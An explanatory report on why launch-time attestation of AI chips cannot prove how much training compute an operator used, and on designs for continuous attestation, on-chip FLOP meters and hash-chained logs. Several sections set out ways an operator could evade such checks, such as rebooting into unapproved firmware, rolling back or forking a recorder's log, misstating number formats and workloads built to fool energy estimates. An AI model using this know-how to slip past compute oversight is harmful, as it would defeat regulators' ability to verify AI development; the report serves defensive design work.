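# Why launch-time attestation cannot verify what AI hardware computed over a period

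## What does an attestation report prove, and what do compute rules ask?

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what a computer chip is and which software it has loaded. The chip uses a secret key to sign a short statement, called the attestation report, and anyone with the manufacturer's public certificates can check the signature. Companies that rent cloud computers use attestation before they send confidential data to a machine they cannot see. NVIDIA, the largest maker of the graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train AI models, introduced it for confidential workloads with its Hopper generation of chips.

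Governments have begun to regulate AI models by the amount of computing used to train them, and researchers have proposed attestation as a way to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty hardware mechanisms for such rules. According to the survey, a developer might one day use attested hardware to prove, among other things, that a model's total training compute stayed under a limit, but attestation of that standard on AI chips still needs research and development. Current reports can't prove this because they describe a machine's state at one moment, while a compute limit applies to work done over weeks or months.

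In this report, the operator runs the chips and makes claims about their use, and the verifier checks those claims. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or another state.

### One attestation, step by step

The usual setting is a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the owner of the physical server cannot read it. Intel and AMD both make processors that do this. A GPU can join the protected zone but cannot form one alone, and Intel (2026), which runs a service for checking such machines, recommends attesting the processor and GPU together. NVIDIA leaves much of the design of the GPU's part undocumented, and the most detailed public account comes from outside the company. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the design by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers on an H100 GPU and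 comparing the results with the company's patents.

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can use it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the key, and further certificates link that one to the company's root certificate. The fused key and the chip's unalterable boot code form the root of trust, which a verifier must trust without proof.

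When the server powers up, the GPU starts in stages. Its boot code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and runs it only if NVIDIA signed it. That piece checks the next, and so on through several control processors. This process is called secure boot. In measured boot, the hardware also computes and records a cryptographic hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the component changes. Security engineers call each hash a measurement, but it identifies code and doesn't measure how much work the chip does.

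The GPU then mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. That key therefore depends on both the individual chip and the firmware that booted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware also prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset, so what a verifier learns about the firmware stays true until then.

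The verifier then challenges the GPU by sending it a nonce, a random number used only once, which the GPU includes in the report before signing it. The nonce lets the verifier confirm that the GPU made the report after the challenge. This prevents an operator from saving a good report, altering the machine, and passing off the old report as new.

The verifier now has a certificate chain and a signed report to check. According to Gu and colleagues, the checking program starts with the certificates, using its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. It then checks the signature on the report, downloads the reference values (the hashes that genuine versions of the driver and firmware should produce), and compares them with the hashes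 in the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. In the combined procedure, Intel's service checks the evidence from the processor, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, and returns one signed token with both results.

Ordinary GPU programs can run only after attestation succeeds. The customer can then release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts a model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event" and presents this as an advantage, because attestation then adds no delay to the running workload. The work that a compute rule concerns begins after this event.

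### What the GPU report contains

The raw report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier's software turns this into a list of claims, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* sets out in full. Most of them record whether a certificate or a reference file passed its checks. The rest describe the GPU and the outcome. Intel's documentation includes a sample token for GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, with these values:

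| Claim | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | GB100 | Type of GPU |
| Device identifier | A 48-digit number | Which individual GPU |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | Software that controls the GPU from the host |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Firmware that starts the GPU |
| Secure boot | True | The GPU accepts only signed firmware |
| Debug state | Disabled | Debugging facilities are off |
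| Measurement result | Success | Hashes match the reference values |
| Nonce | 64 hexadecimal digits | The verifier's challenge |

This is most of what matters to a cloud customer about the GPU. It also has some use for a regulator, because any trustworthy record of work would have to come from a known chip running known firmware.

But no claim on NVIDIA's list identifies which kernels (programs that execute on the GPU) ran, counts the operations, gives the hours of use or names the model in memory. NVIDIA uses the phrase "runtime measurements" for the hashes that come from the device itself, as opposed to the reference values, and those hashes cover the driver and firmware. A GPU that is about to train a new model and one that is about to answer chatbot queries can have the same driver, firmware and settings. Their claims would then be identical apart from the device identifier and the nonce.

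The evidence from the processor covers the virtual machine as well as the hardware, and can link the machine's launch to a known software image. It contains hashes of code but no measure of how much work the machine did.

Some GPUs already have circuits that come closer to counting computation. Ansari, drawing on a RAND analysis, notes that the H100 has performance counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and power, among other things. But Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables these counters in full confidential mode, because an outsider could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. They remain available in a separate developer mode. NVIDIA designed confidential mode for customers, whose privacy here conflicts with a regulator's interest in totals. A meter for regulatory use would need its own protected circuit or firmware.

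### How many GPUs one attestation can cover

Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, so it matters whether attestation works for more than one at a time. Confidential computing supported workloads across several GPUs by April 2026, but published accounts conflict on this. Ansari's survey from that month states that such workloads are not yet supported, a claim that comes from an older paper.

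Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reported that the software releases of the time would attach only one confidential GPU to a virtual machine. The August 2025 version of Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper describes two ways of attaching eight. On Hopper servers, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs to one virtual machine but leaves traffic between them unencrypted. On Blackwell servers, NVIDIA encrypts that traffic too. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU operation for the H100, H200 and B200, provided every GPU in the server goes to the same virtual machine. Intel's June 2026 documentation allows up to eight GPUs in one attestation request. The 2026 paper by Gu and colleagues still describes tests on a single GPU, but it attributes this to the server they used.

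Beyond the single server with eight GPUs, NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which contains 72 GPUs. It is harder to tell how far this has got in practice. In the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) promised to describe the company's solution for several machines together. They also listed difficulties, including how to bind separate components into a single trusted system. Without such a binding, an attacker might pass along a report from a different machine or swap one component for another.

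If one attestation covers at most eight GPUs, a cluster of 50,000 GPUs needs 6,250 attestations. Attesting a 72-GPU rack at a time would cut that to about 700, which is more convenient, but the reports would still contain the same fields listed in the table. A verifier with all the reports would know that the chips were genuine, but not whether any two of them had worked on the same model.

### Training compute and a 58-day example

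A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training an AI model takes a very large number of these operations, and the amount of computing used is usually measured by their total. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures how fast the computing is done.

Ansari gives three reasons why rules rely on compute rather than on data, algorithms or the finished model. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips. The number of operations, unlike most properties of a model, is a simple quantity and a rough proxy for capability. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer.

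One weakness of the proxy, Ansari notes, is that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, while the European threshold stays fixed unless regulators amend it. A more immediate problem for verification is that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking those figures in any of the three.

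To see what such a check would involve, take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Its compute is the product of three things:

training compute = number of chips × effective speed per chip × time

A chip's effective speed is lower than its advertised maximum because it spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips. At an assumed effective speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Spread over 50,000 chips, the run would take 58 days. At half the assumed speed, it would take 116 days.

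Suppose all 50,000 GPUs produce valid attestation reports on the first morning. The verifier can count the participating chips from the reports and determine their maximum speed from the hardware model. The reports do not record how fast the chips ran afterward or for how long. The nonces date the reports to the very start of the 58 days, a period of about five million seconds. The reports would be equally valid if the cluster completed the training run, stood idle from the second day, or spent the eight weeks serving an existing model.

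Launch-time attestation is better suited to checking rules about computing capacity than rules about cumulative compute, meaning all the FLOP that went into a model. For example, a US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements for cloud clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. An attested list of chips would provide much of the evidence needed to check that capacity, provided the list was complete. Checking a rule about cumulative compute requires evidence about what happened after the list was made.

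That evidence must show three things. The first is how much the chips computed in total, across all chips and the whole period. The second is what the computation was for. Serving a finished model to users (inference) also uses FLOP, so under a training rule, a total of 10^26 that is half inference counts differently from one that is all training. The third is which model the work produced. Developers often start from an earlier model, resume from a saved checkpoint or train on data that another model generated, so a verifier who finds 10^26 FLOP of training still has to decide which finished model or models it counts towards.

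## Why does a valid report at launch leave the following weeks unproved?

Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs and permission to use them only to serve an approved model to users. On day 0, every GPU answers the verifier's challenge and every report passes. The next 30 days could go in two ways.

In the serving history, the operator loads the approved model and answers queries all month. In the training history, the operator loads a training program and builds a new model. At the effective speed assumed in the 58-day example, the month of training comes to:

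10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just over the European Union's threshold. But the verifier has the same 10,000 reports in both histories, because the GPUs signed them before the histories diverged.

A verifier with nothing but those reports has to treat both cases alike. Accepting them lets an undeclared training run through, and rejecting them punishes an operator who kept to the rules. The same point in terms of probability:

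odds of training, given the reports = odds beforehand × P(reports | training) ÷ P(reports | serving)

An operator can get valid reports as easily before training as before serving. The reports are therefore equally likely in either case, so they do not change the odds that the operator trained rather than served. Stronger cryptography would not help, since the example already assumes genuine chips, firmware that reports accurately and unbroken keys.

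The general objection is older than compute rules. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) traces it to earlier security research, including an argument by Kil and colleagues that attestation must cover a system's behaviour while it runs as well as its state at boot. Current descriptions of the technology reflect this limit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) states that when every check passes, the verifier has evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state".

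Cloud customers can accept that a launch report doesn't prove what the machine computes later, because they supply the workload, but under a compute rule the operator both chooses the work and controls the machine.

### What the measurements leave open

The hashes in a report identify software that can run almost any application. Gu and colleagues note that users can move existing applications into NVIDIA's confidential mode without changing them. A report with the approved hashes therefore does little to show which application will run.

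The processor's evidence has the same weakness. According to *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025), the hardware usually measures only the virtual machine's firmware. A stricter arrangement, measured direct boot, adds the operating system's kernel, the small file system it starts from and its boot settings. The hardware does not measure applications and containers (packaged programs) that start later, which is when training code, data and weights would normally arrive.

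A valid report at launch also does not show which programs the GPU runs afterwards. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at NVIDIA, describes GPU attestation as limited to "static, load-time verification". When the processor sends a program, called a kernel, to the GPU, the GPU's runtime software does not check that it is the intended one. A research system called SAGE checks a kernel's hash as it loads, but that would not stop someone from running one legitimate kernel in place of another. An NVIDIA GPU can also execute code that reached its memory as ordinary data. Lindenmeier and colleagues worry about intruders who exploit these weaknesses, but an operator subject to a compute rule needs no exploit, because the operator already chooses which kernels to run.

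Even a verifier who knew which code ran would not know how much work the chips did, since the same program can run for an hour or a month. A count of operations alone would not be enough either. If the chips worked equally hard in both histories, a counter would read about 10^25 FLOP in each, and the operator could claim that all of it was for serving.

The operator can also restart the machine in a different state. According to Gu and colleagues, a change to the GPU's confidential mode takes effect at the next reset. An operator could therefore pass attestation on day 0, restart with other software on day 1, train for four weeks, and restore the approved state on day 29. The reports from day 0 and day 30 would both be valid. An operator with another 10,000 GPUs that never produced a report could train on those instead.

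A launch report is enough when the attested cluster is too small to break the rule in the period covered, provided the verifier has good reason to believe that the list of chips is complete. For example, a hundred GPUs running at ten times the assumed speed would complete about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, a tenth of the European threshold. Clusters that can train frontier models are far larger than this.

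### Why repeating the report gives no total

Challenging the GPUs more often would not solve this problem. With one challenge an hour, each GPU would produce 720 reports in 30 days, and the cluster would produce 7.2 million. But the driver and firmware can stay the same throughout both histories. If they do, the reports would match except for their nonces and signatures, and the odds that the cluster was training would not change.

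A newly signed report can contain old measurements. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, explains that a new nonce forces the device to make a new signature but not necessarily to collect the other claims again. For example, the measurement of a piece of boot software would normally change only when someone updates that software.

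*Parma* (2023) describes how AMD's security processor adds to a running hash while the virtual machine loads, then finalises it when the launch is complete. Later reports carry that finished value, so a report requested on day 30 contains a hash from day 0. A few fields are current as of the report. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the technology, explains that the newest format lists the security fixes active at launch and those active at the time of the report. The fields the guide describes cover the machine's identity, software and platform settings, and none of them is a counter of work done.

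Repeating the attestation makes it harder to restart the machine unnoticed, because a GPU in the wrong state when challenged will fail. But each report still covers only a moment. To measure total computation over a period, the verifier needs a quantity that accumulates between reports, as distance does on a car's odometer.

### Attesting a fixed workload or a recorder

However, the two histories produce the same evidence only because the measured software can do both kinds of work. If the operator runs software that can do only one kind, a launch report can support conclusions about the following weeks.

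One way to make a launch report cover the following weeks is to attest software that can run only one workload. For example, a launch image could contain a program that serves one model, refuses weights with a different hash, and cannot accept other code. The image's hash would then rule out training on those GPUs for as long as the image kept running. Parma partly does this with "attested execution policies", so that the attestation also covers the rules about what may run later.

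*Beyond Training* (2026) applies the same idea to individual results. It describes attested inference, in which an outsider can confirm that a specific model in a specific protected configuration produced a given output. Google and Amazon sell the underlying protected machines, but *Beyond Training* found that neither offers such proofs through the programming interface of its main service for running models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to training, where a chip could sign a certificate that particular code and data produced a particular model. They note that developers have already released a limited version as open-source software.

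If the image runs a fixed training program, a signature on the result could even show the run's total compute. Suppose the image performs exactly 500,000 training steps of 2 × 10^19 FLOP each and then signs the finished weights. The signature would show that the run had finished and had used 10^25 FLOP. The launch report alone would show only that the run had begun, and neither the report nor the signature would rule out a second run of the same image.

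A fixed image would give AI developers less flexibility. They often write in languages such as Python, in which a program can load or generate more code as it runs. The image would have to forbid this, and every correction to the training code would require a new image and another attestation.

The other way is to let the operator run anything but include a trustworthy recorder in the measured software. Galanou and colleagues built such a system for AMD's confidential virtual machines. They put the recorder into the launch image, so the launch hash covers it. Once the machine is running, the recorder attaches small programs to the Linux kernel at the points where it handles sensitive operations, and logs the events specified by a chosen policy. It then signs the evidence with a key tied to the machine's hardware report. The verifier uses the launch report to check that the recorder is genuine,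 and the log to see what happened afterwards.

Galanou and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the log linked a finished piece of software to the environment that built it. In the other, it recorded changes to a machine's configuration after boot. They report low overhead, but neither task involved metering a GPU.

AMD's report format has room for a hash of such a log. Software inside the virtual machine can supply 64 bytes of its own data, which the security processor includes in the signed report. The processor signs whatever data it receives, so the hash is only as trustworthy as the software that supplied it. The launch measurement helps by identifying that software.

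With either method, the verifier needs more than the report from day 0. If it relies on a fixed workload, it must know that the image kept running. If it relies on a recorder, it must also obtain the recorder's log.

### What a recorder has to see and remember

A recorder is useful only if it captures all the relevant work. One that missed a tenth of the work in the training history would leave 10^24 FLOP unexplained. A recorder in the operating system can log that a Python program started, but may not capture which code the program then generated or which kernels the GPU executed. A meter inside the GPU could count the operations but could not identify their purpose without other evidence.

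The recorder's identity and keys also need protection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for logging training on chips, specifies an identifier that nobody can alter, hardware that boots only signed firmware, and strong protection for the signing keys. An operator who extracted a key could fake a chip's logs.

The operator must also be unable to roll the recorder back to an earlier state. Suppose the recorder keeps its log on an ordinary disk, and the operator copies the disk on day 0, trains for 20 days, restores the copy, and serves the approved model for the last 10 days. The restored log contains 10 days of serving, with every signature intact, and the missing 20 days look like time when the machine was off. The operator could also fork the recorder by running two copies from the same starting point and showing the verifier only one. Galanou and colleagues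 leave both attacks out of scope. A defence needs memory that the operator cannot roll back, such as a counter on the chip that only goes up.

An operator can also return a chip to old firmware with a known flaw, because secure boot accepts any version with the manufacturer's signature. Chips can prevent this with a ratchet, a stored version number that sets the oldest firmware the chip will accept. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) points out that the operator can still keep using a flawed release indefinitely if it is newer than the number in the ratchet. The paper therefore proposes that owners advance the ratchet when they install new firmware, and recommends using attestation to check that they have.

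### How to show that the firmware never left

Even a perfect recorder is useless if the operator can remove it between checks. Baker and colleagues require the firmware to be "continuously present, rather than only present for occasional checks", and name four main ways to show that it is.

The simplest approach is to make secure boot impossible to turn off. Many devices let their owners disable it, and a firmware update could remove that option. If every permitted version of the firmware contained the recorder, the chip could not run without it. Baker and colleagues caution that manufacturers have tried to lock devices this way before and left flaws that others exploited.

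Another option is a hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. If the counter has the same value on day 30 as on day 0, the chip did no work under unapproved firmware. The counter must be large enough not to wrap around to its starting value. On a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would wrap in about three seconds and a 64-bit counter in about 390 years.

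A verifier could also send attestation requests at random times and demand quick answers. If a chip spends *d* days in the wrong state and receives an average of *q* requests a day, the chance that no request arrives during that time is e^(−*qd*). With one request a day, the chance is about 96% for one hour in the wrong state but only about 1 in 10 trillion for a 30-day training run. The answer must arrive faster than the chip could restart in the approved state, or the operator could train until a request came and then switch back. Baker and colleagues note that this time limit may rule the method out for clusters cut off from outside networks. The method also detects only a change of firmware. If the approved firmware permits training and contains no recorder, the chip can train and still answer every request correctly.

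The last option uses sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters, to show that the machine ran continuously. Baker and colleagues also describe a software check for continuous power. The verifier sends the chip a password at boot, and the chip keeps it only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If the chip can return the password a month later, it has probably not lost power in between.

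Most of these methods depend on secure boot or on secrets inside the chip, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips protect either well enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update but generally cannot fix hardware flaws in a finished chip. An operator with physical access has additional ways to attack the chip.

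### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

The security industry has begun work on the gap for its own reasons. In July 2026 MITRE, a US not-for-profit research organisation, released a draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* for checking confidential machines throughout their working life (MITRE, 2026). MITRE developed it with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, and the University of Kansas. The draft was open for public comment until 31 August 2026, and the working group plans to release an open-source reference implementation later.

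The problem, as Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, put it, is that a workload may pass its check at boot and then load unauthorised code. They divide the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | Main evidence | When the system checks it | Could it separate serving from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine hardware, firmware versions, GPU model, driver and confidential mode | Mainly at boot | No, if both use the same platform |
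| Image | Hashes and signatures of the operating system, containers and other declared software | At boot and when containers start or change | Yes, if training needs an undeclared container |
| Runtime | Changes to the kernel, new processes, network connections and patterns of system calls | Every 60 seconds by default | Sometimes, if training causes unexpected activity |

At the default interval, each machine would undergo 43,200 runtime checks in 30 days. Software inside or next to the protected zone compares the evidence with expected values and sends a signed verdict. The system counts it as a failure if a machine stops reporting for twice the interval. A restart begins a new session, and the machine must pass a complete attestation again before anyone trusts it. Under these rules, an operator who restarted into unapproved software on day 1 would lose the verifier's trust within minutes.

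The framework is less helpful against an operator who trains under the approved system. Spina and colleagues let the company that runs the application define normal behaviour. This makes sense when the company wants to catch intruders, but under a compute rule the company is the one being inspected. It could list its training program as expected activity, and the machine would pass. The raw evidence stays inside the protected zone, so an outside verifier would see only the verdict.

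A regulator would therefore have to write or approve part of the policy. The framework could accommodate this because the platform's vendor already sets the reference values for the kernel and monitoring software, and customers cannot override them. A recorder for compute rules could be included in that protected software.

The framework's coverage of AI work is also incomplete. Model files can exceed 100 gigabytes, which makes hashing them at every boot too slow, so the system checks their integrity as it decrypts them. This check could show which existing model a machine loaded, but it does not cover weights that the machine creates during training. Spina and colleagues warn that their file measurements may miss code that a program loads or generates as it runs, and that data on the GPU's own behaviour is "not yet standardized". None of the evidence they list includes a count of operations,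 so a machine could pass all 43,200 checks whether its GPUs had trained at full speed for the month or done nothing.

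## How could a chip measure its own work and report it at intervals?

A recorder for compute rules would therefore need its own meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic design in which meters in the chip would count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. A protected area of the chip would collect the readings, and a security module would sign them with the chip's own key, as in an attestation report.

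The signature protects a reading only after the chip signs it, so O'Gara and colleagues want designers to secure the meter, the protected area and the connection between them.

### What a meter can count

Compute rules set their limits in FLOP, but other quantities are easier to count. Each differs from FLOP in its own way:

| Quantity | Why it can overstate FLOP | Why it can understate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
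| Clock cycles | The clock runs while the chip waits for data | It cannot, if the verifier assumes the chip's top rate for every cycle |
| Operations on matrix circuits | The chip pads matrices with zeros and repeats some calculations | Other circuits do some of the work |
| Memory traffic | Copying data involves no arithmetic | The chip can reuse data it has already fetched |
| Network traffic | Chips also exchange data for other purposes | Work inside one chip causes no traffic |
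| Energy | Idling and moving data use power | Some chips and number formats use less energy per operation |

Even a direct count of operations depends on what counts as one operation. AI chips mostly perform multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Each is two FLOP, so a verifier who confused multiply-accumulates with FLOP would be off by a factor of two. Counting instructions is even less reliable, because a single matrix instruction on NVIDIA's older V100 chip performs 8,192 FLOP, while an ordinary instruction performs far fewer.

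### From clock cycles to an upper limit

A cycle counter is simple to build, and it gives a firm upper limit on FLOP. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from NVIDIA, give the formula for a GPU's top speed:

peak FLOP per second = number of multiprocessors × FLOP per cycle in each × cycles per second

An H100 has 132 multiprocessors. Each contains tensor cores, circuits for multiplying matrices, which together perform up to 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. At their maximum of 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second. Without the clock speed, the formula gives the most that the chip can do in one cycle:

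132 × 4,096 = 540,672 FLOP

A chip that reports *N* cycles has therefore done at most 540,672 × *N* FLOP of 16-bit matrix work. A full day at the maximum clock speed is 1.58 × 10^14 cycles, or at most 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP. At the effective speed assumed in the 58-day example, the chip would have done 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The reading would be the same if the chip had waited for data all day with its clock running and done almost no work.

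Counting cycles gives a tighter limit than counting hours, because GPUs slow their clocks to control heat and power. In one test by Pedersen and colleagues, an H100 multiplying large matrices averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second. A limit calculated from its cycles would be 26% lower than one calculated from its running time and maximum clock speed.

The verifier also has to allow for number formats. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the limit doubles if the verifier has no evidence of the format. The chip's general-purpose cores can contribute up to 256 more operations per cycle in each multiprocessor, about 6% of the 16-bit figure for the tensor cores.

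The usefulness of such a loose limit depends on the size of the cluster. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs on H100s, which averaged about 25% of peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. But the cycle count would allow for up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit, so the verifier could not rule out a run above the threshold. For 1,000 chips, even the 8-bit limit would be only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier could rule out such a run on those chips in that month.

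### Counting the matrix work

NVIDIA's GPUs already have a counter that comes closer to measuring FLOP. It gives the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active. Pedersen and colleagues multiply this share by the ratio of the chip's clock speed to its maximum clock speed to estimate what fraction of its peak computing speed the chip achieved.

The first tests of the method used single matrix multiplications, for which the exact number of operations was known. The estimates were usually slightly too high because tensor cores process matrices in tiles of fixed size. If a matrix doesn't fill the last tile, the software pads it with zeros and the chip multiplies those too. This padding added about 2–5% to the estimates on average for large matrices, but could add more than 50% for small ones.

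To save memory, training software may also discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. In one run on 256 GPUs, the developer's formula left out this repeated work and gave a utilisation of 26%, while the counter gave 34%. Including the repeated work raised the developer's figure to 33%. A compute rule would have to state whether padding and repeated work count, or the developer's figure and the meter's could disagree even when both are accurate.

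The tensor-core counter misses work on the general-purpose cores. This hardly matters in ordinary training, since matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer. An operator could evade the meter by moving the multiplication to the general-purpose cores, but these are about sixteen times slower on an H100. Misstating the number format would be a more practical way to mislead a verifier. The counter reads the same for an active cycle in 8-bit or 16-bit format, although an 8-bit cycle can contain twice as many operations.

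The 608 jobs show how the method performs outside controlled tests. Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with the figures that the training software calculated from each model's design. The correlation was only 0.53, partly because the software's formulas were wrong for 82 of the jobs. In one case, an error roughly tripled the reported FLOP, so developers' own figures can be unreliable even when they are reported honestly. Without those 82 jobs, the correlation rose to 0.78, but about one job in six still differed by more than ten percentage points, which is a large error when the average utilisation is 25%.

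The counters did better over a long run. During 30 days of training on 6,144 newer GPUs, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point on average. However, this run mixed number formats, so converting its utilisation into FLOP required information from the developer on how much work used each format.

### Estimating FLOP from energy

Energy gives a separate estimate that does not depend on operation counters. The basic formula is:

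FLOP ≈ (energy used − energy for idling, moving data and other overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

*FLOP Around and Find Out* describes a test on two V100s of an estimator that combined power readings with measures of memory and network activity. The test used 88 small training workloads, two-thirds of them to calibrate the formula and the rest to check it. The median error was 15.1%. Leaving out the memory and network data reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network that used all the signals reduced it to 10.4%. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes an earlier version on a single-board computer. That version's error was below 10%, although its sensor could not separate the GPU's power from the main processor's.

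The V100 test also included workloads designed to deceive the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst case understated the true figure by 41%. With an error that large, a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to be 9.4 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. All the workloads used 16-bit numbers, so the test does not show how well the calibration would work for other formats.

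Energy is convenient for periodic reports because H100s already keep a running total of it. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) read that total once a minute to monitor 208 H100s in production for four weeks. The difference between two readings is all the energy used between them, including short bursts that a once-a-minute power reading could miss.

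### The periodic attested report

A report for compute rules could add a meter reading and a log to the contents of an ordinary attestation report. One possible format is:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | Links the report to one chip and its key |
| Firmware measurement | Identifies the code that operates the meter |
| Report number | Shows whether a report is missing |
| Session number | Goes up by one at each restart |
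| Meter reading | Gives the total so far |
| Time | Gives the end of the period covered |
| Challenge | Shows that the chip signed after the verifier's request |
| Log head | Fixes the contents of every log entry so far |

The chip signs all the fields together, so an operator cannot combine the time from one report with the meter reading from another.

The log head comes from a hash chain. Each time the chip adds an entry, it computes:

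h_k = H(h_(k−1), record_k)

Here record_k is the new entry, h_(k−1) is the previous log head, and H is a cryptographic hash function. The verifier knows the starting value, h_0. Because each head depends on the one before it, changing an old entry changes every later head.

The head stays the same length as the log grows, so the entries can be as detailed as the rule requires. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that describing every kernel sent to an AI chip would take about 10 kilobytes a second, or 6 gigabytes a week. The operator could keep such a log on site, like an aircraft's black box, and hand it over only after an incident. The entries could be stored on an ordinary disk if the chip kept the latest head in a small secure memory and could use it to detect changes.

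The report's time field requires a clock that the operator cannot adjust. A cycle counter is a poor substitute because it stops when the chip is off. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a chip used a cycle counter to time its permits, an operator could leave the chip unused and save the permitted time for later. The verifier can also check the reported time against its challenge, because the chip must have signed the report after the challenge was sent and before the report arrived.

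### Three reports from one chip

Suppose an H100 reports once a week. Its meter counts cycles in which the tensor cores are active, and each report adds one log entry with the opening and closing readings for the week:

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Session | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meter, in 10^14 cycles | 4.4 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| Log head | h_1 = H(h_0, record_1) | h_2 = H(h_1, record_2) | h_3 = H(h_2, record_3) |

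The verifier subtracts each reading from the next and finds that the chip was busy in the first and third weeks and nearly idle in the second. If all the work used 16-bit numbers, the total was at most 9.4 × 10^14 × 540,672, or about 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP.

If the operator withholds the second report, the numbering jumps from 1 to 3, and the verifier can't compute h_3 from h_1 without the missing entry. The third meter reading still includes the second week's work, so the verifier knows the total but not how it was split between the two weeks. Withholding the latest report is worse for the verifier, who notices only when it is overdue and has to assume that the chip might have worked at full speed since the previous one. For one week, that is up to 6 × 10^20 FLOP in 16-bit format.

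Suppose the operator cuts the power on day 14, which resets the meter to zero. By day 21 the reading is 4.4, lower than the previous 5.0, so the reset is obvious. If the next report came on day 28 instead, the reading could have reached 8.8 and would look normal, but the session number would still reveal the restart.

Restarts are routine, so a practical design has to allow them. In Petrie and Aarne's design for counting FLOP, each restart begins a new session with the counter at zero, and the verifier can add up the sessions. Because the counter resets, the chip must save its reading before it loses power. If it saved only once an hour, an operator could train for 59 minutes, store a checkpoint, cut the power and repeat, and the log would show no work. The chip could prevent this by logging a full hour of work at the start of each session.

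An altered entry is easier to catch. If the operator edits the second entry to show less work, hashing it with h_1 no longer gives the h_2 that the chip signed. To make the log consistent again, the operator would need the chip's private key to re-sign the second and third reports.

The chain protects entries only after the chip has written them. If someone has slowed the meter or cut its connection, every signature and hash will still be valid, but the total will be too low. The three reports would look the same whether the chip had trained a model or served one. Even with an accurate meter, the total could be twice as high if the work used 8-bit numbers. Since the reports cover one chip, a verifier would still need a way to add up thousands of reports for a single model without counting shared work twice.

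### Where the meter could go

Ansari compares three places to put the meter and rates on-chip metering overall as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

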